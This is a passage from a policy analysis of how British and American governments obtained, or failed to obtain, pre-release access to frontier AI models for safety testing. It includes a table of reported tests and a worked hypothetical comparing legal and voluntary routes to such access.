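| One unnamed frontier model | By May 2024 | Yes | AI Security Institute | Strong that a test took place, though this may be Gemini Ultra again |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic's launch announcement | Strong |
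| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | October 2024 | Yes | Joint report by the British and American institutes | Very strong |
| o1, OpenAI | December 2024 | Yes | Joint report by the two institutes | Very strong |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | March 2025 | Unclear | Google's reply to parliamentarians | Weak on timing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 2026 | Before the general public, but perhaps not before approved partners | The Next Web | Strong on the test, weak on timing |
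| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes, to test its safeguards | Anthropic's statement on the export restrictions | Fairly strong |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | No | AISI director's letter, in ITPro | Strong on the fact, weak on the reason |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | Yes | AISI director's letter, in ITPro | Strong |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic; GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not | ITPro, relaying Politico | Moderate. Politico used unnamed sources, and neither company confirmed the report |
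| Gemini 4 Argon, Google | Autumn 2026 | AISI was testing it in October, before wider release | Minister's speech, in The Tribune | Strong that tests were under way, weak on when they began |

The table probably makes the scheme look more successful than it was, because AISI and the developers have good reason to publicise tests that went ahead and little reason to mention models that AISI never saw. The two clearest reports of withholding, in April 2024 and September 2026, reached the public through journalists.

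It also shows very little about how deep the access was. A yes might mean a few days of ordinary queries or several weeks with a version of the model that had no safeguards. Apart from the joint reports of 2024, few sources state how long AISI had a model or whether it could fine-tune it. None suggests that a developer gave AISI the weights of an unreleased model.

### Consent from two places

After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision to leave AISI out a "worrying precedent", because in his view AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. If he was right, the decision also reduced the quality of the testing.

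Defenders of the voluntary scheme could point out that one developer had held back one model, while another had supplied its strongest, Astra, in the same month. The Next Web suggested judging the scheme by the next launch. If Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI first, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception, but if it did not, and OpenAI also withheld its next model, AISI would lose the access its work depended on. Both companies reportedly held back the models they launched on 22 September, but within about three weeks the October announcement restored at least some of the access.

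Mandatory testing under British law would have solved only part of this problem. A statute could have barred companies from offering a frontier model in the UK until AISI had examined it, and companies that wanted British customers would have had a strong reason to comply. But if the US government told a company not to share its model, the company would have had to disobey one government or stay out of the British market. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved partners, and at launch no organisation outside the US had it, so a ban on British sales would initially have cost Anthropic nothing.

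Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects the American position to harden. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the most pessimistic version of his forecast, but Narayan's caution about whether it will last is closer to McBride's view than to Sunak's 2025 view.

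In 2023 Sunak needed the consent of three companies, and the Biden administration was setting up its own testing institute to work alongside his. By 2026 AISI also needed the White House not to object. The June promise could not have ruled out an objection, since the US government had no part in the promise.

The British government has continued to ask AI companies for their cooperation. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independently evaluating their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. He also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage the risks. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for projects including frontier AI testing and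 stronger cyber defences. He did not announce a law requiring any company to submit a model.

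## Choosing a route in July 2023, worked through for one unreleased model

Suppose that on 3 July 2023 an official learns that an American company, here called Larkfield, will release a new frontier model on 31 October, 120 days later. The official wants government experts to test before then whether the model would help with cyberattacks. The company and the scenario are invented, but the laws, deadlines and precedents are real.

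Larkfield's staff and computers are in San Francisco, and its British subsidiary in London only sells subscriptions. It has finished training the model but will keep adjusting it until 10 October, three weeks before release. It has already tested how well an early version writes attack code but has not shared the results. In this example, Larkfield has also made the promise of "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in June.

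### Six routes and six questions

| Route | Whom officials may ask | What they must show first | What they may demand | Time to answer | If the company refuses | Who may see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA survey | Almost any organisation in the US | A purpose within the DPA, and a lack of adequate data | Written answers, documents and test results | BIS sets the deadline; in 2024 it proposed 30 days | Subpoena, court order, a fine of up to $10,000 or prison | BIS, and probably the department that wanted the survey |
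| DPA priority order | A company able to supply the service | A link to national defense and a genuine purchase | Queries, if the company already supplies that service | The order sets the date | Criminal penalties, though the company can sue | The agency that buys the service |
| FTC study order | Most businesses | That the FTC needs the answers for its duties | Written answers and supporting documents | 45 days in the 2024 orders | Court order and daily penalties | FTC staff, and law enforcement agencies for their own cases |
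| FTC civil investigative demand (CID) | Any legal entity | Reason to believe it has information about a possible violation | Documents, answers, testimony and "tangible things" | The FTC sets the date; OpenAI had to meet staff within 14 days | Court order | Mainly FTC staff |
| CMA notice | In July 2023, only a company with a UK connection | A published market study notice, or reasonable suspicion of a competition breach | Documents and information, including forecasts in a market study | The CMA sets the date | Up to £30,000, plus up to £15,000 a day | The CMA, and other regulators for certain purposes |
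| Voluntary request | Anyone | Nothing | Anything, including a version without safeguards | As long as the company likes | Bad publicity at most | Whoever the company agrees to |

Larkfield can refuse the voluntary request more easily than any of the others, but it is the only route with a realistic chance of getting testers a version without safeguards, which the official needs. A priority order might let them run ordinary queries. The other four routes would produce only documents, unless the doubtful argument that a CID could reach the weights succeeded.

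### What could arrive within 120 days

The official does not know how quickly an agency will act, so the timetable below gives two estimates. The faster one is based on the assumption that the agency drafts and sends its demand within 30 days, and the slower one is based on the pace of a real case.

| Route | If the agency hurries | At the pace of a real case | Access before 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
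| DPA survey | BIS sends it on 2 August and gets answers on 1 September | BIS sends it on 29 September and gets answers on 29 October | Training facts, documents and test results |
| DPA priority order | Pentagon staff start typing queries in early August | No known case involves an unreleased model | Up to three months of ordinary queries, or none |
| FTC study order | The FTC sends it on 2 August and the report is due on 16 September | Answers are still coming in during April 2024 | Documents and test results, perhaps incomplete |
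| FTC CID | The FTC sends it on 2 August and meets the company by 16 August | The FTC sends it on 16 October and meets the company by 30 October | Documents and perhaps testimony, or only a first meeting |
| CMA notice | The CMA opens a market study and writes to the British subsidiary in August | The CMA reports on 17 November | The subsidiary's sales records |
| Voluntary request | Testers start on 1 October | No test before release | Anything from nothing to fine-tuning |

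The later date for the DPA survey is based on the timing under Executive Order 14110. BIS sent its survey to AI developers 88 days after President Biden signed the order, and the rule it later proposed gave companies 30 days to answer. On that schedule, Larkfield's answers would reach BIS after 118 days, two days before the release. If they were incomplete, the 14 days that the proposed rule allowed for corrections would end on 12 November, 12 days after the release.

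Sending a few questions to a few companies might have taken less than 88 days. It could also have taken longer, because BIS had a presidential order that specified what to ask about, whereas in July 2023 the official would first have had to persuade the bureau to act at all.

The slower dates for the FTC are rougher estimates. Companies were still supplying information for its study of AI partnerships eight months after receiving their orders. The FTC's demand to OpenAI leaked 105 days after CAIDP's complaint, but the FTC may have begun work before the complaint or sent the demand well before the leak. For the CMA, the table uses the 137 days its 2023 review of foundation models took. The slower estimate for a voluntary request is based on Britain's experience that year, when there was no public record of a test before release in the nearly five months between the June promise and the Bletchley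 summit.

### The case in Washington

An official in Washington should start with a survey and a request, both sent in the same week. BIS would send the survey to Larkfield and two or three of its rivals. It would contain a dozen questions about models under development, including what tests each company had run on the models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The stated purpose would be to learn whether defense contractors could safely rely on such models.

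The request would be a letter to Larkfield's chief executive, asking for access to the model itself. It should be specific, because Larkfield could otherwise decide what "access" means. The letter should name the version, ask for the safeguards to be turned off, and propose a start date and the number of queries. It should also say which officials will see the findings and ask for an engineer to answer questions.

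On 21 July, 18 days into the case, seven real companies publish their commitments at the White House, including a promise to test models before release, partly through independent experts. The official can ask Larkfield to make the same promise and to accept government experts as the independent testers.

BIS sends the survey on 2 August, and Larkfield answers on 1 September. Suppose Larkfield reports that its staff tried 200 times, always with the safeguards on, to get a working exploit from the early version, and succeeded twice. The official now knows that the model can sometimes produce one and that nobody has tried with the safeguards off. In a voluntary summary, Larkfield might have written only that the model "performed poorly".

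The official can now make a much more precise request to repeat the 200 attempts on a version without safeguards. Larkfield can no longer object that the government doesn't know what it wants. It also knows that if it refuses, the government's only evidence will be the two successes, and the lack of results without safeguards will be obvious.

The two sides spend September agreeing terms. Government testers start on 1 October with a nearly finished version, using Larkfield's own computers so that the weights never leave the company. They repeat the most important tests on the final version from 10 October and report a week before release. The schedule would be tight but not unreasonable. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article on voluntary testing, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggest that developers might agree to tests two or three weeks before general release. President Trump's June 2026 executive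 order asks developers for more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it gives the government 30 days to examine a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners.

Testers would be hard to find because the US had no AI safety institute until after October 2023. They would have to come from defense and intelligence agencies or from contractors. The official should ask Larkfield to agree in writing that the testers may also read its survey answers, because the confidentiality rule leaves some doubt about how widely BIS can share those answers.

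Even if the negotiations failed, the survey would give the official certified test results two months before release, and the official could ask Larkfield to fix particular weaknesses. But neither the documents nor the tests would give anyone the power to stop the launch.

The other American routes are better kept in reserve. Priority orders are common, and the Pentagon puts its "DO" rating on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021). But Larkfield could reject an order for a model it does not sell, and the official might spend August in court. An FTC study could obtain the same documents as the BIS survey, but sharing them with cyber experts would be harder. A CID would make sense if Larkfield had told customers that it tests every model thoroughly and the survey answers suggested otherwise.

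Larkfield might object that its rivals would launch first if it held its model back for testing. Section 708 of the DPA could help, because it lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and protects them from antitrust claims for carrying it out. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use one to adopt shared safety standards or to agree on a pace for larger training runs. Baker found no apparent record of such agreements before the Covid-19 pandemic and thought the section confusing enough to deter people from using it. The government sponsored one for medical supplies on 17 August 2020, about five months after the pandemic reached American hospitals. If an agreement among AI developers took as long, it would come too late for Larkfield's launch.

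### The case in London

An official in London has much weaker powers. The CMA would have to open a market study or suspect a competition breach before sending a notice, and since the February 2023 judgment it could not be sure of compelling the parent company in San Francisco to respond. Larkfield's London subsidiary would have to respond, but it controls no test reports. If the subsidiary ignored a notice from mid-August, 75 days before the release, the largest possible penalty by launch day would be £1,155,000, and the CMA would probably not have imposed it by then.

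The official therefore has to rely on the June promise, and should spend the first week trying to turn it into specific terms. The letter to Larkfield would be much the same as the one from Washington. It would quote the prime minister's phrase, "early or priority access", and propose that for this model the phrase means being able to query it without safeguards from 1 October. If Larkfield replies that it had only meant priority access to released models, the official at least learns this in July, with time to tell ministers.

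The Foundation Model Taskforce had hardly any researchers that summer, so the official would also have to hire outside testers by October. Larkfield could reasonably ask who would do the testing before agreeing to prepare a special version for them.

The UK government's best source of pressure was political. It was planning an international AI safety summit for the autumn. DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) mentioned the summit when reporting the June promise. Larkfield's chief executive would presumably want to attend and hear the prime minister praise the company. The summit opened on 1 November, the day after the invented release, so a refusal would be recent news when journalists arrived.

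The British official could also ask Larkfield for a copy of its answers to BIS, which Larkfield could share even though the bureau normally could not. Larkfield would already have written the answers, so this would take much less work than producing a special version of the model. The UK government might well end up with the survey answers in September and ordinary query access around launch day, which would be more than the June promise clearly required but less than the official wanted.

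### Signs that a request is failing

A company rarely refuses a government outright. The official is more likely to receive friendly replies until the launch makes the request pointless. Several things would suggest by the end of August that this is happening:

- Larkfield has agreed to "access" but has not said which version, on what dates, or with which safeguards on.
- The start date keeps moving towards 31 October, or Larkfield offers access "at launch". By then the official could buy an ordinary account.
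- Larkfield sends a summary in place of results. Without the prompts, the number of attempts and the outputs, nobody can tell how hard its testers tried.
- Larkfield wants to choose the tests. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* that current practices suit companies better than the public or regulators, and that large technology companies favour tests of performance and of risks to their reputation. A company might offer a thorough test of whether its model insults people and put off the one on exploits.
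- Larkfield asks BIS for one two-week extension after another. Four of them would move the survey answers from 1 September to 27 October.
- Larkfield says it must first consult another government. This happened to British testers in 2026, if the reports of a White House request are right.

The official should decide in July what to do, and when, if these signs appear. In Washington, an incomplete answer on 1 September would be a good reason to prepare a subpoena. In London, the official could ask a minister to call Larkfield's chief executive, and to say publicly before the summit that the company had not supplied the model.

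### The unused power as leverage

The Washington plan depends partly on Larkfield knowing that the government has powers it has not used. Baker argued in his 2021 paper that the mere availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". His example was the Covid-19 vaccine. By prioritising some contracts and talking to manufacturers about what it needed, the Biden administration seems to have got most of what it wanted without using the DPA's sweeping power to allocate goods. Baker thought it also helped that companies expected Biden to use the Act fully, because he had said before taking office that he would.

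The argument is sensible, but the vaccine makers were in an easier position than Larkfield. They wanted to sell vaccines, and the government wanted to buy them. Larkfield would be letting outsiders search for faults in a product it was about to launch.

Apart from the risk of prison for executives, the penalties for ignoring a survey are too small to deter a large company. Losing government business may not hurt much either. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, while the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year by February 2026. At that rate, the contract was worth at most about 1.4% of one year's revenue. Developers were smaller in 2023, but they also sold less to the government.

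A threat could also prompt a lawsuit. Baker listed six likely challenges to new uses of the DPA. A company could argue that the demand was unrelated to national defense, did not follow the statute or regulations, violated the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or relied on a power that had lapsed through disuse. Most of these arguments look weak against a short survey, but Larkfield could get what it wanted without winning the case. If a judge paused the demand for two months, the model would be on sale by the time the pause ended.

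Larkfield would have its own reasons to settle out of court, though. Baker pointed out that litigation can expose trade secrets and development milestones, if only through press coverage, and a company that has kept its launch date quiet would not want to argue about it in public. The government would also have good reason to settle, because a ruling against it would end the power's usefulness in every later negotiation.

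The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 shows how leverage can fail. Rozenshtein observed at the time that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not change its behaviour, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by the end of the week. A senior defense official had told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model for the Pentagon without any safeguards (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic objected to this on principle, so a larger penalty might not have worked. The company even seems to have gained customers from the dispute. Harris and Cho note that Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump told agencies to stop using it.

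The official in the Larkfield case would be asking for something much easier to accept. Testing would take a few weeks and risk leaks, but it need not offend anyone's principles. The public would probably also have less sympathy for a company that refused. Ball and Frazier think developers would agree to a testing period partly because no developer wants news reports that it bypassed federal tests and cyberattacks followed.

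A power may have more effect on other companies once the government has used it. The Center for American Progress argues that the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models made later requests "voluntary" in name only. Its main example is OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which the government had requested. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. That is plausible, but OpenAI attributed the limited launch to its continuing work with the government. In July 2023 Larkfield had no such example to worry about.

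Using a power can damage cooperation as well. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the government restricted Anthropic's model in June 2026 even though the company had shown it to officials before release. Other developers might conclude that showing a model early only gives officials more time to find a reason to restrict it. The Washington official could reduce this risk by promising that the government will not surprise Larkfield with the testers' findings on launch day, and by telling the company about any problem as soon as the testers find it.

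British officials could hardly use the argument in 2023 because they had no strong power over an American developer to leave unused. They could warn that Parliament might pass a law if the promises failed, but Sunak weakened that warning by saying he would not rush to regulate.

### Did officials have to rely on promises?

People still disagree about whether governments relied on promises in 2023 because the law gave them no way to get access to a model. Ball and Frazier support this explanation for the United States. They reviewed the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, and concluded that compelling a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the DPA. They describe the part of the DPA that contains section 705 as a miscellaneous collection of administrative provisions that Congress never meant to support a programme for vetting products.

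Members of Congress have acted as if this is right. In November 2026, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The bill does not prove that existing law lacks the power, but its sponsors evidently did not want to rely on an argument about the word "property" in a 1950 statute.

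Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* linked a Commons committee's worries about AISI's access to models with AISI's lack of power to compel it. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to need more powers.

Others can reply that officials left useful powers unused. LawAI agrees that existing law could not support a full system of oversight, but describes some of the available powers as "shovel-ready". Baker called section 705 clear and strong, and wrote in April 2021 that the government could use it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expected companies outside the defense industry to fight this, and wanted the government to test the section's limits before it urgently needed to know them. Nobody acted on the suggestion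 for more than two years. BIS then used its existing powers to send a survey within three months of Biden's order.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ball and Frazier are right that officials had no dependable way to compel a test of the model, and nothing in the Larkfield case suggests otherwise. But this does not explain why the US government did not ask for documents, since Ball and Frazier accept that section 705 lets it obtain information from companies and inspect their records. If American officials had surveyed developers in spring 2023, they could have learned what the developers' own tests had found and then asked for access knowing what they were looking for.

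A survey would have had drawbacks. Few people in government could have interpreted the answers, and a legal fight might have damaged relations with companies that were then offering to cooperate. These are good reasons to keep a survey short, but weaker reasons not to send one.

British ministers have a better defence, because they probably could not have used a legal notice to get even test reports from a company in San Francisco. They had to rely on promises, but they could lawfully have asked the three companies to say in writing which models they would provide, when, and with what safeguards. The companies might have refused, which would have left Sunak with less to announce at London Tech Week.
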